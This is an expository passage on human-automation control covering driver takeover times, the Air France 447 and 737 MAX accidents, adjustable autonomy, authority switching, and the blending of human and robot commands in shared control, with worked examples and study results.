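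Adaptive automation moves tasks between person and machine during the work, for example when the person becomes overloaded. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance* describes an experiment in which 30 people had automation for between 0% and 100% of the time. The proportion affected their workload and how well they did a second task, but had little effect on their awareness or performance on the main task, which depended more on the level of automation. This suggests alternating control is more useful for managing workload than for keeping people aware, though switching in response to a person's actual state might work better than following a fixed schedule.

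Another idea is to insert test faults so that the person regularly has something to find. Vigilance research supports this, because people detect a larger share of signals when signals are common. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for tools in pictures of cluttered bags. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Airport X-ray machines apply this idea by adding images of weapons to pictures of real luggage and then showing the screener that it was a test.

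Bainbridge objected to deliberately making the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's experiment suggests that less trust might be useful, since people kept checking automation whose reliability visibly varied. But too much checking can also hurt performance. Bainbridge mentions a study in which operators did worse with a computer aid because they still made the decisions themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer. Tests that the system immediately identifies as tests partly avoid these problems, because they check the person's attention without making the automation less reliable. They may still increase false alarms if they work mainly by making people more willing to report a fault, and they give practice only with the kinds of fault that the designer inserts.

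Better displays help most when the signal is hard to notice. In vigilance experiments, people detect more signals when the signals are stronger or last longer, up to about four seconds. Showing and sounding a signal together works better than doing either alone. Moving the display is less effective. In 1997 Indramani Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman put the automated task in the centre of the screen, where their 12 participants could hardly avoid seeing it. Participants with constantly reliable automation still missed its failures.

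Bainbridge also suspected that operators may learn less about how the plant works when a display presents information in a form that needs no thought. She wanted automation to fail obviously and to display any unusual corrections it was making to keep conditions normal. A warning that the autopilot was holding the wheel far to one side would have alerted the China Airlines crew to the problem while the aircraft was still flying level.

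All these remedies work only if the person has time to act after noticing the fault. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge considered a reliable automatic response necessary, whatever it cost. She concluded that engineers should not build the plant if they could not provide such a response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

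## Passing control between person and machine

Whether a person can recover from a machine's failure depends partly on how quickly they can take control. Researchers have measured this most thoroughly in cars. When a Level 3 car signals the driver to take over, the handover has several steps and can fail at any of them.

### The steps of a handover

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at 100 kilometres per hour while its driver watches a film on a phone. The lane markings end 194 metres ahead, and the software can't steer without them.

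1. The car detects the limit ahead.
2. It sounds an alert, called a takeover request. At its present speed it will reach the limit in 7 seconds, which is the driver's time budget.
3. The driver looks up and works out what is wrong.
4. The driver puts down the phone, takes the wheel and moves a foot to the pedals.
5. The driver steers or brakes deliberately.
6. The driver steadies the car.

Researchers usually stop timing at step 5. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, defines takeover time as the time from the alert to the first deliberate input, such as pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way down. Step 6 can take longer than all the earlier steps combined. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to press a button for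 manual control and another 3.89 seconds to bring the car properly under control. The slowest driver took 21.2 seconds for the second part.

If the driver never responds, the car needs a fallback state. It can prepare for this by slowing down as soon as it sends the request, which also gives the driver more time. A car that travels at speed v and would reach the limit in T seconds can stop just before it by braking steadily at

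a = v/(2T)

At 100 kilometres per hour with a budget of 7 seconds, the deceleration a is 2.0 metres per second squared, which is gentle braking. The car then reaches the limit in 14 seconds instead of 7 and stops there. But a stationary car in a motorway lane is a hazard, and the car can pull over to the roadside only if it can still steer. An airliner can't stop in flight, so someone has to fly it from the moment its autopilot disengages.

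### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The table shows the differences found in studies that compared two conditions directly.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
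|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Reading or watching something, hands free | +0.29 s |
| Any alert instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Alert by sound or vibration instead of by sight alone | −1.41 s |

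The figures for closed eyes, traffic and the type of alert each rest on five or fewer studies.

People take longer when they have more time. The average of almost 20 seconds comes from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so it doesn't show that those drivers were unable to act sooner. But if one takeover makes the next a second faster, experiments that repeat the event underestimate the time needed by a driver who hasn't had to take over for months. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car.

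A designer also can't set the time budget by the average. Takeover times have a long tail of slow drivers, and Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that collisions happen in that tail. Suppose that takeover times average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for skewed data. Half the drivers then respond within 2.7 seconds, but 1 in 50 still hasn't responded after 7 seconds.

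Experimenters often use a time budget of 7 seconds, although some have found that drivers still understand the situation poorly when it runs out. Liang and colleagues treat the budget as takeover time plus a buffer for completing the manoeuvre. In the studies they compared, the recommended budgets ranged from 5 to 15 seconds, and the buffer averaged 6 seconds, more than twice the takeover time. If the budget is very long, a driver who looks up and sees nothing wrong may dismiss the request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore favour a budget that adapts to the driver and the road. The car would have to predict the driver's takeover time and detect early enough that it is reaching its own limit.

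Drivers who have too little time to take over hurry and then struggle to control the car. *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* found that drivers reacted faster in more urgent situations but handled the car more harshly, and the whole takeover lasted longer because they needed more time to regain control.

### Mode confusion and automation surprise

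The drivers in these experiments usually get a clear signal that control is being transferred, but operators of more complicated machines may not know what the automation is doing. A mode is a setting that determines how a machine behaves. Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about which mode the machine is in, and it causes the operator's next action to have an unexpected effect.

An automation surprise occurs when the machine does something its crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, drew on simulator studies, incident reports and conversations with airline pilots, who asked questions such as "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" Surprises were most likely when the automation acted without an immediately preceding instruction, the crew had gaps in their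 understanding of how it worked, and the automation gave weak feedback about what it was doing and would do next. Some autopilots meet the first condition when they change mode by themselves in response to sensor readings.

Crews usually discovered the misunderstanding when the aircraft flew past the altitude at which they expected it to level off, rather than from their displays. By then they had less room to recover. Managing the automation also takes more work when something goes wrong, which adds to the heavy workload that Bainbridge described.

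### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The flight computers rejected the inconsistent readings, disconnected the autopilot and automatic thrust, and switched from "normal law" to "alternate law", a set of control rules with fewer protections. Unlike normal law, alternate law does not prevent the pilot from raising the nose so far that the wings stall, or lose much of their lift.

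The Flight Safety Foundation gives this sequence, based on the final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau.

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The pilot at the controls says that he has them |
| Within about 10 s | He raises the nose to 11 degrees, and the aircraft climbs |
| 11 s | The other pilot announces the loss of speed readings, then alternate law |
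| 31 s | The speed on the left-hand display returns to normal |
| 46 s | The stall warning sounds again; the first pilot continues to raise the nose |
| 93 s | The other pilot presses a button to take priority; the first takes it back without a word |
| 97 s | The captain returns from his rest |
| 263 s | The recording ends |

The pilot took the controls at once, which makes this an excellent takeover by the measure used in driving studies, but the crew failed to understand the situation or steady the aircraft. The BEA attributed the pilot's first nose-up movement to startle, but did not think startle explained why he continued it. No message on the screens clearly identified the problem, and guidance symbols on the display may have prompted him to raise the nose. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, yet neither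 pilot mentioned it. When the first pilot finally took the right action and lowered the nose, the speed readings became valid again, which restarted the warning.

Returning control to the machine can also go wrong. The BEA report records a later European directive telling crews not to reconnect the autopilot after such a failure until the speeds had been consistent for 30 seconds, because the aircraft might suddenly pitch.

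### The Boeing 737 MAX

Unlike the automation on Air France 447, which handed control back too abruptly, a system on the Boeing 737 MAX called MCAS kept acting against the pilots. It pushed the nose down when sensor readings indicated that a stall was close. In October 2018, a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered it on a Lion Air flight, which crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff. Five months later, a similar malfunction led to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines MAX. The two accidents killed 346 people.

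In principle the pilots could override MCAS by cutting power to the motor it used, but they first had to recognise the problem among several simultaneous alerts. The US National Transportation Safety Board, quoted in Aerospace America, found that this combination of alerts did not prompt the crews to carry out the correct procedure immediately. Boeing had also not told pilots that MCAS existed. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, the company had followed official guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer.

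Three seconds is close to the average takeover time in driving experiments, where most participants get a single clear alert, so it is an optimistic assumption for a crew facing several alerts and a system they have never heard of. An override is of little use if the person can't recognise in time that they need it. The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019) quotes the Indonesian investigators, who said the assumptions about pilots were consistent with industry guidelines but "turned out to be incorrect".

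Both accidents began with false sensor readings. The Airbus computers compared several sensors and gave up control when the readings disagreed. MCAS relied on one sensor, so it had no other reading to compare and kept pushing the nose down.

### When the machine should prevail

There is still a good case for letting a machine override a person, or act without one, when the person can't act in time. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes road tests in which two cars sounded their alerts only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving the lane. Few drivers could respond that quickly. On Air France 447, the protections of normal law would have prevented the stall despite the pilot's inputs if the computers had still had reliable speed readings. Emergency braking, which Uber had disabled in Tempe, is meant for drivers who react too late.

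A simple comparison helps to separate good cases from bad ones. Let q be the probability that the danger is real when the machine acts, L the harm that the action then prevents, and C the harm that it does when there is no danger. If the person can't respond either way, the machine should act when

qL > (1 − q)C

Suppose that needless emergency braking does a hundredth of the harm that necessary braking prevents. Automatic braking is then worthwhile even if only 1 activation in 50 is necessary. But needlessly pushing an airliner's nose down at low altitude can destroy the aircraft, just as a stall can. The harm of a needless action (C) is then about as large as the harm a necessary one prevents (L), so the machine has to be right more than half the time, and it is never right when a broken sensor triggers the action. Designers can reduce C by limiting how far and how often the machine may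 act, and can raise the share of activations that are necessary (q) by requiring sensors to agree.

### Strategies for asking and taking back control

When a decision can wait a few minutes, the machine can ask a person and decide how long to wait for the answer. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes Electric Elves, a team of software assistants that rescheduled meetings and ordered lunches for the researchers' own group. Each assistant learned which decisions its user wanted to make. At first, it waited indefinitely for the user's answer while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then set a limit of five minutes, after which the assistant decided by itself. One assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly meeting when the time ran out. Another, following a rule it had learned, postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five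 minutes at a time.

Their solution was a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of handovers and changes to the schedule. In their notation, H(5)A means that the human has five minutes to decide and then the agent does. D stands for a change that buys time, such as delaying the meeting. The expected value of a strategy without D is

EU = ∫ P(t) [Q(t) − W(t)] dt

P(t) is the probability density of getting a decision at time t, Q(t) is the quality of that decision, and W(t) is the penalty to the team for waiting until then. A D action carries a fixed penalty but delays the rise in W.

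For example, suppose a decision is worth 10 points if the user makes it and 6 if the agent does. The user's response time is exponentially distributed with a mean of 10 minutes. The meeting starts in 5 minutes, and every minute of waiting after that subtracts 1 point. Delaying the meeting by 15 minutes also subtracts 1 point.

| Strategy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| The agent decides at once | 6.0 |
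| Ask the user and wait indefinitely | 3.9 |
| Ask, and let the agent decide after 5 minutes | 7.6 |
| Ask, delay the meeting after 5 minutes, and let the agent decide after 20 | 8.9 |

Waiting indefinitely is the worst choice here, even though the user makes the best decisions. Delaying the meeting is worthwhile as long as the penalty is less than about 3 points.

Electric Elves used this kind of reasoning around the clock for several months and made thousands of decisions about when to act alone. Scerri and colleagues report that these decisions were consistently sensible, but the users included the researchers themselves, and the worst result of a mistake was a missed meeting or an unwanted presentation. The model also needs estimates of how good each decision will be and how soon the user will answer, which are harder to get for rare emergencies.

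*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar strategies for current AI agents, which would also have to consider whether an action is reversible. The paper warns that passing a decision to a person does not help if that person lacks the context, time or expertise to make it.

### Flip-Team and the likelihood of an override

A transfer-of-control strategy handles one decision at a time, but a vehicle needs a controller at every moment, and the choice of controller affects where the vehicle goes next. Banik and Hovakimyan (2025), in *Flip Co-op*, therefore made the identity of the controller part of the system's state, alongside position and speed, for example. They developed the idea into Flip-Team in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026). The person and the machine never have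 control at the same time, so the system never blends their commands.

At each time step, the person and the machine can each request a change of controller or do nothing. Control passes from the person to the machine only when both request it. It passes from the machine to the person when both request it, or with probability p, the override likelihood, when only the person does. In the model, both have the same objective, which is to minimise a total cost that includes h for each request by the person and a for each request by the machine.

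Let Δ be the extra future cost of leaving the machine in control. An attempt to override alone costs h and saves pΔ on average, so it is better than doing nothing if Δ is greater than h/p. An agreed handover costs a more but is certain to work, so it is better than overriding alone if Δ is greater than a/(1 − p). Overriding alone is therefore the best choice only when Δ lies between h/p and a/(1 − p), and that range exists only if

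p ≥ h/(h + a)

With the paper's values of h = 0.3 and a = 0.2, the threshold for p is 0.6. A person with p = 0.7 should override alone when Δ is between 0.43 and 0.67. For a person with p = 0.3, overriding alone is never the best choice, but an agreed handover is still worthwhile when Δ exceeds h + a, or 0.5. The published theorem gives this limit as a/(1 − p), or 0.29, so following it would lead to some handovers that are not worthwhile. Banik and Hovakimyan suggest that when p is below the threshold, the system should alert the person or make it easier to take over.

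The researchers tested Flip-Team on a simulated four-rotor drone that moved only up and down and had to descend to a target height. The simulated human corrected errors faster than the autonomous controller, but at a higher cost. The researchers set p at 0.3 early in the descent, 0.7 in the middle and 0.4 near the end.

| Who has control | Average total cost |
|---|---|
| Flip-Team's choice | 40.5 |
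| Always the human | 43.2 |
| Always the machine | 45.6 |
| The human whenever the error is large | 55.3 |

Flip-Team's cost was 6% lower than with the human always in control and 11% lower than with the machine always in control. The paper's conclusion gives these reductions as 35% and 47%, which contradicts its results table. Here, the costs of switching made the last strategy, the obvious rule of calling in the person whenever performance drops, worse than never switching.

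The "human" in these runs was an algorithm that worked at full skill from its first step, whereas drivers need several seconds to steady a car after taking over. Each run lasted only 3 seconds, about as long as an average driver needs to respond to an alert, and in that time Flip-Team switched control 1.8 times on average. The program was also given p in advance. For real use, Banik and Hovakimyan propose estimating p from how often the person has overridden the machine when given the chance. But this method would give the same estimate for an attentive supervisor who sees no reason to step in as for one who has fallen asleep.

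## Combining human and machine commands

In shared control, the person and the machine act on the same plant at the same time, unlike in Flip-Team, and a rule combines their commands into one. Goertz, who pioneered remote arms, proposed an early example in 1963, a manipulator that could turn a crank even when the operator's hand movements were imprecise.

Suppose that someone with a joystick is steering a robot arm towards one of two cups on a table. Many times a second, the system goes through these steps:

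1. It reads the person's input, here the push on the joystick.
2. It infers which cup the person wants.
3. It computes its own command, a movement towards that cup.
4. It combines the two commands and sends the result to the motors.
5. It returns feedback to the person, such as a camera picture or a force on the joystick.

The person reacts to the feedback, so the machine's help affects the next input that it has to interpret.

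### The blending rule

The usual way to combine the commands is a weighted average:

u = (1 − α)·u_human + α·u_machine

The arbitration weight α is the machine's share of the command. At 0 the person has full control, and at 1 the machine does. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, showed that many older forms of assistance can be described this way, including forces that push an arm away from obstacles and artificial guides that hold it to a path. Switching control between the person and the machine is the special case in which α is always 0 or 1, as *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) notes.

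Blending corrects imprecise commands. If a person aims 20 degrees wide of a cup and the machine aims straight at it at the same speed, an equal blend misses by only 10 degrees. But if the machine has picked the wrong cup, the same rule turns a well-aimed command away from the right one.

The simplest choice is a fixed α, which gives the same amount of help whether or not the machine has identified the goal. Many systems instead raise α with their confidence in the inferred goal. One measure that Dragan and Srinivasa use is

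c = max(0, 1 − d/D)

where d is the distance to the predicted object and D is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. If D is 40 centimetres, confidence is 0.75 at a distance of 10 centimetres. There is a trap here. If the system measures d from the robot's hand, its own help raises its confidence, even when it is heading for the wrong object.

*Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) describes making α depend on nearness to danger. A designer can also make α depend on how well the task is going. These rules can conflict. For example, a machine near an obstacle may detect it clearly but be unable to infer where the person wants to go.

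The rule is still in use. *SAPS* (2026) combines an operator's commands with those of a pretrained AI model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. It compares a complete takeover, an equal blend, and a blend whose weighting depends on how closely the two commands agree in direction.

### Inferring the goal

The simplest prediction is that the person wants the nearest object. This ignores where the hand came from. Dragan and Srinivasa's alternative compares the path so far with the best path to each object. In its simplest form,

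P(G | path) ∝ P(G) × exp[−(C_so far + C_remaining − C_direct)]

C_so far is the cost of the path already taken, C_remaining is the cost of the best route from the current position to object G, and C_direct is the cost of the best route from the start to G. The sum in brackets is the detour the person would have made if G were the goal.

Suppose cost is distance in units of 10 centimetres, and the hand has moved 3 units. Cup A was 4 units from the hand's starting point and is now 2.5 units from the hand, so the detour is 3 + 2.5 − 4 = 1.5. Cup B was 6 units away and is now 3.2 away, so its detour is 0.2. Cup A is nearer, but if both cups were equally likely at first, the probability that cup B is the target is now 79%.

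The method assumes that people move fairly directly towards their target. Some of Dragan and Srinivasa's users moved one joint at a time, which looked like a detour whichever object they were reaching for. When one object stands behind another, the method also favours the farther one after a small deviation from the straight line.

### Timid and aggressive help

To find out how much help people want, Dragan and Srinivasa had eight students use a robot arm to grasp one of two objects. The students controlled it with their own arm movements, which a camera tracked. With timid help, the robot's share of control, α, rose with its confidence in its prediction but never reached 1. With aggressive help, the robot took over completely once its confidence passed a threshold. The researchers told the robot the goal in some trials so that its prediction would be right. To make it wrong at first in other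 trials, they had the robot predict the nearest object when the student had to grasp the farther one.

A wrong prediction added about 30 seconds to a task, when the average task took 28. Aggressive help was faster than timid help on hard tasks when the robot was right, and slower whenever it was wrong. Dragan and Srinivasa estimated that aggressive help saves time overall only if the robot is wrong in less than 16% of cases. This implies that a wrong takeover loses about five times as much time as a right one saves (0.84/0.16 = 5.25). The study had only eight people and one kind of task, so the exact threshold is uncertain, but the imbalance explains why a designer might keep α low even when the machine is usually right.

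A system can also detect when it has wrongly taken control. When the robot did so, users quickly moved against it, which lowered its confidence and returned control to them.

### How two safe commands make a collision

Suppose a robot is 30 centimetres from an obstacle that reaches 10 centimetres to either side of its path. The person steers 30 degrees left and the machine steers 30 degrees right, both at 10 centimetres per second. Either command alone would carry the robot 17 centimetres sideways by the time it drew level with the obstacle, which is enough to clear it. An equal blend of the two commands cancels the sideways movements and keeps the forward one, so the robot drives straight into the obstacle.

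An unequal blend is often no better. The sideways movement is

17.3 × |1 − 2α| centimetres

and this exceeds 10 only if α is below 0.21 or above 0.79. If neither side changes course, every weight in between causes a collision.

Safe commands can pass an obstacle on either side, so linear blending, which averages the human and machine commands, can combine two safe commands into one that hits the obstacle. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes this weakness but still counts linear blending among the most widely used methods. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) reports a search of simulated cases that found such collisions even when the simulated person steered almost perfectly.

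Measuring agreement between the commands may miss the problem. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones. In the example, the commands are 60 degrees apart, so the score is 0.5, which looks like moderate agreement.

### Planning with both intentions

*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (Trautman, 2015) proves that linear blending is not optimal in general for combining agreement, safety and efficiency. It also identifies a case where blending works, which requires the person and the machine each to have a single preferred course.

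A simple case shows why. Suppose that a bell curve describes each side's preferred steering angle, with variance σ_h² for the person and σ_m² for the machine. Multiplying the curves gives a new one whose peak is exactly the blend, with

α = σ_h² / (σ_h² + σ_m²)

The machine's command gets more weight as the person's intention becomes less certain. But near an obstacle, the person and the machine each have two acceptable courses, so each one's probability curve has two peaks, and a single average loses that information.

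Trautman's alternative keeps the whole distribution. It scores each pair of human and robot paths by how likely the person is to intend the human path, how good the robot path is for the robot, and how well the two agree. Suppose the person's inputs suggest a 70% chance of passing left and a 30% chance of passing right, while the machine's planner gives left 40% and right 60%. If both paths must pass on the same side, left scores 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 and right scores 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, so the robot passes left. Driving straight ahead scores almost nothing, because neither the person nor the planner would choose it. However, the system needs a good model of what the person might do and has to recompute the joint plan as new measurements arrive.

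### Helping before the goal is clear

A person's intention is often unclear at the start of a movement. Rather than wait for a confident prediction, a system can choose the command with the lowest expected cost over all the possible goals:

minimise Σ b(g) × C_g(u)

where b(g) is the probability of goal g and C_g(u) is the cost of reaching it after command u. If both cups are at the far end of the table, moving the arm there helps with either. One version, called hindsight optimisation, calculates each cost as if the system will know the goal from the next step onwards. This makes the calculation manageable, but the system then never makes a movement just to find out what the person wants.

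Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, combine this kind of averaging with a weight set by uncertainty. Their system infers the goal from the operator's joystick movements and gaze. It measures uncertainty as entropy, scaled so that Ĥ is 1 when all the objects are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. It then plans a short way ahead to minimise

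Ĥ‖p − p_h‖² + (1 − Ĥ) Σ b(g)‖p − g‖²

where p is the position of the robot's hand and p_h is the position that the operator commands. Without obstacles or speed limits, the minimum is at

p = Ĥ p_h + (1 − Ĥ) Σ b(g) g

This is the same blending rule, with α = 1 − Ĥ. The machine's target is the average position of the objects, weighted by probability. Extra constraints keep the robot away from obstacles, but the average can still be a poor target. If two of six objects are equally likely and the rest are ruled out, Ĥ is ln 2/ln 6 ≈ 0.39. The machine then supplies 61% of the command and aims midway between the two likely objects.

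Genua and colleagues had 20 people use a game controller to pick items out of a container in a set order, and compared their system with two others. One left the user in control until the hand came close to a target known in advance, then took over. The other weighted its help by the distance to every object.

| Weight depends on | Average time per item | Joystick input | "I felt I was in control" (1–7) |
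|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the goal | 4.4 s | 19.7 | 5.65 |
| Nearness to a known target | 11.2 s | 49.8 | 5.80 |
| Distance to every object | 24.7 s | 108.1 | 3.10 |

The average machine share was 0.68 with the uncertainty rule and 0.23 with the known target, but people's ratings of control did not differ significantly between the two. The distance rule often pulled the arm towards unwanted items because the items lay close together. People felt least in control when the help was wrong, rather than when the machine helped most. However, the experiment had only 20 participants, too few to show that the two best systems felt the same, and it had no purely manual condition.

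### Guidance the person can feel

When a blending rule combines a person's joystick input with the machine's command, the person can find out what the machine did only by watching the result. In haptic shared control, the machine pushes on the same control the person is holding, so the person can feel its command and resist it.

Suppose that a car's automation turns the steering wheel towards an angle θ_m as if through a spring of stiffness K_m, while the driver's arms pull it towards θ_h with stiffness K_h. The wheel settles at

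θ = (K_h θ_h + K_m θ_m)/(K_h + K_m)

This is also a blend, with α = K_m/(K_h + K_m), but the driver can change α by tensing their arms. If relaxed arms are as stiff as the automation, α is 0.5, and it falls to 0.2 when the driver tenses to four times that stiffness. The driver can therefore resist the automation without finding a button or waiting for software to recognise an objection. The opposing forces can still leave the wheel pointing at the obstacle, but the driver feels the disagreement before the car has moved far.

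Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Adaptive Shared Control for Magnetically-Driven Bimanual Dexterous Micromanipulation*, used force feedback in a task where direct touch is impossible. Operators moved two magnets to steer a 4-millimetre robot through branching channels that imitated blood vessels. Their hand controllers pushed back when the robot came near a wall and pulled gently towards a planned path. Sensors measured how hard the operators gripped, and a firm grip signalled that they wanted more control.

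A neural network set α for each hand from the camera image, the grip and the distance to the walls. Three researchers had labelled 5,000 video frames with the share of control they thought suitable, and the network learned to reproduce their judgements. Eight people tried four kinds of control on three routes.

| Control | Time | Wall contacts | Smoothness (0–1) | Workload (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
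| Manual | 22.5 s | 2.24 | 0.86 | 6.7 |
| α fixed at 0.5 | 21.6 s | 1.92 | 0.83 | 5.8 |
| α of 0.7, then manual near the goal | 19.4 s | 1.65 | 0.78 | 5.0 |
| α adjusted continuously | 13.7 s | 0.45 | 0.98 | 3.2 |

The fixed blend was hardly faster than manual control and took a longer path, so most of the benefit came from choosing when to help. The sudden switch made movements jerkier than any other method. But the network had trained on recordings from the same channels, so the results may not apply to new channels.

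The experiment also did not isolate the effect of the forces. The pull towards the path shrank in proportion to 1 − α, so operators felt the machine's plan least when the machine had the most control. This avoids a struggle over the hand controller but gives up part of the reason for using haptic guidance.

### Steering as a game

A driver who feels the wheel resist will push harder, and the automation may then push harder too. Game-theoretic models of this interaction give each side its own objective and calculate how each responds to the other.

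Suppose that a driver is trying to move a car 1 metre left while the automation's target is 1 metre right. The shift y is the sum of their efforts, and each side minimises

(y − own target)² + 0.1 × (own effort)²

At the Nash equilibrium, where neither the driver nor the automation can do better by changing its effort alone, both push with an effort of 10 units and the car goes straight on. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to an effort and the other responds. If the driver leads, the driver's best choice is an effort of only 1.6 units, and the car moves 0.76 metres to the right. The driver saves effort but gets a result close to the automation's target, so leading here means committing first and doesn't give the driver final control over the result. Giving the automation the driver's own target protects the driver. *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors*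 (Wu, Zhao and Yu, 2025) describes one design that does this, in which the driver leads and the automation follows the path that the driver intends.

Wu and colleagues' own controller handles speed during a lane change and adds its command to the driver's instead of averaging the two. They simulated a car moving into the gap between two others while the car in front braked and then accelerated. The simulated driver switched at random between two driving styles fitted to recorded traffic.

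The lane change took 7.51 seconds without assistance and 4.59 seconds with full assistance. Assistance also kept the braking from spreading, reducing the speed disturbance of the car behind from 1.59 to 0.86 times that of the car in front. But the automation supplied about three-quarters of the control effort and often pushed against the driver. A version with a penalty on its own effort took 5.98 seconds and made smaller, smoother corrections.

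Wu and colleagues describe this version as preserving the driver's authority, but they measured the size of the automation's commands, and no live driver took part. A real driver who felt the car speed up unexpectedly might brake, and the model does not include that reaction.

### A construction robot with an override

*A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot built to install brackets on the outside of buildings. The operator wears a virtual-reality headset and moves the arms with hand controllers. The designers set in advance how much weight the operator's and the robot's commands get at each stage of a task. The operator has more control during the approach to the wall, and the robot has more while aligning the drill and pressing it in.

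The system resolves conflicts by a strict order of priority, starting with an emergency stop that halts all motion. Limits on workspace, speed and force come next. The operator's override ranks third and takes effect when the operator holds the grip button. The automatic routine runs when nothing above it applies. The override replaces the blended command instead of being added to it, so the operator doesn't have to outpush the robot. The override is still subject to the same limits as the robot's own commands, and a safety filter can reduce or reject it. During drilling, the emergency stop is the only intervention available. It takes about 0.12 seconds, in which an arm at its top speed of 15 centimetres per second moves almost 2 centimetres.

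Ten people who had never used such a system each did every task ten times by direct teleoperation and ten times with shared control. The automatic mode ran 100 times without an operator.

| Task | Teleoperated | Shared | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drill a hole | 53% | 82% | 96% |
| Place a bracket | 4% | 81% | 97% |
| Fasten a screw | 3% | 68% | 93% |
| Drill with 25% of the target area hidden | Not tested | 81% | 91% |
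| Drill with 75% of the target area hidden | Not tested | 73% | 33% |

The person made the results worse under good conditions but more than doubled the success rate when the camera could see little of the target. Part of this advantage came from operators being able to correct the position and retry a step, whereas the automatic mode could not change its plan. A robot that could detect its own failures and retry might close some of the gap. Compared with teleoperation, shared control also reduced the reported workload of drilling from 61.7 to 32.9 on a 100-point scale.

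Another test shows that it matters which steps the person keeps. When people chose the target and brought the drill near it, 88% of the holes succeeded. When they also did the fine alignment, success fell to 72% and the average error in the drill's angle rose from 3 to 12 degrees. People in the main experiment also did three of the five steps, or 60% of the work, but they withdrew the drill at the end instead of aligning it, and the angle error was only 2.2 degrees. The comparison is imperfect because operators had more freedom to recover in the main experiment, but it suggests that a person's average share of the work is a poor measure of whether they are doing the parts that suit them.

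### Sense of control and responsibility

Better performance doesn't always make people want more help. On easy tasks in Dragan and Srinivasa's study, some users preferred timid help even when it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. On hard tasks, some strongly preferred the aggressive mode for its precision. One user said help was good "if you can tell that [the robot] is doing the right thing". Dragan and Srinivasa later concluded in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013) that the weight should depend on the context and even on the user.

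Users can also feel in control when they are not. In the 2012 study, some users followed the robot's movements during aggressive help without realising that they were no longer steering. They were content because the robot was going where they wanted, but if there had been an accident, their account of who caused it would have been unreliable.

Farhadi and colleagues argue that keeping the human as leader preserves both the sense of control and accountability. Blending human and machine commands can make that hard. Wang and colleagues limit α, the machine's weight, to 0.9 so that the operator keeps at least 10% of the control. If the machine commands 1 centimetre per second at that weight, the operator has to command 9 centimetres per second in the opposite direction to stop it. The operator can also grip harder, but how much difference that makes depends on the network. An operator with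 so small a share of the control cannot fairly take all the blame for the result.

When the left and right commands combine into a collision, neither the person's steering nor the machine's plan was unsafe. The fault lies in the rule that averaged them, so the designer who chose that rule is the more natural person to hold responsible. The answer would be different if the person had steered at the obstacle and the machine had been too weak to correct it. Investigators can tell these cases apart only if the system records both original commands and α at every moment, not just the final movement, so that they can replay what each command would have done alone.

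Blended actions can also affect what a machine does later. When a person corrects a robot that is running a learned policy, the system in *BlenDAgger* (2026) blends the correction with the policy's command, carries out the result and trains the policy on it. Unless α is 0, the policy learns partly from its own output. Anyone tracing a later mistake back to the training data would need to know how much of each "human" correction came from the person.

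## Automatic limits set in advance by people

The construction robot's limits on speed, force and workspace take priority over its operator's override. People set those limits before the robot started work, and the software enforces them faster than anyone could react. Engineers use this arrangement wherever a process can go wrong before a person can correct it. They decide in advance what must never happen and build a simple mechanism to prevent it.

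### Interlocks and safety shutdowns

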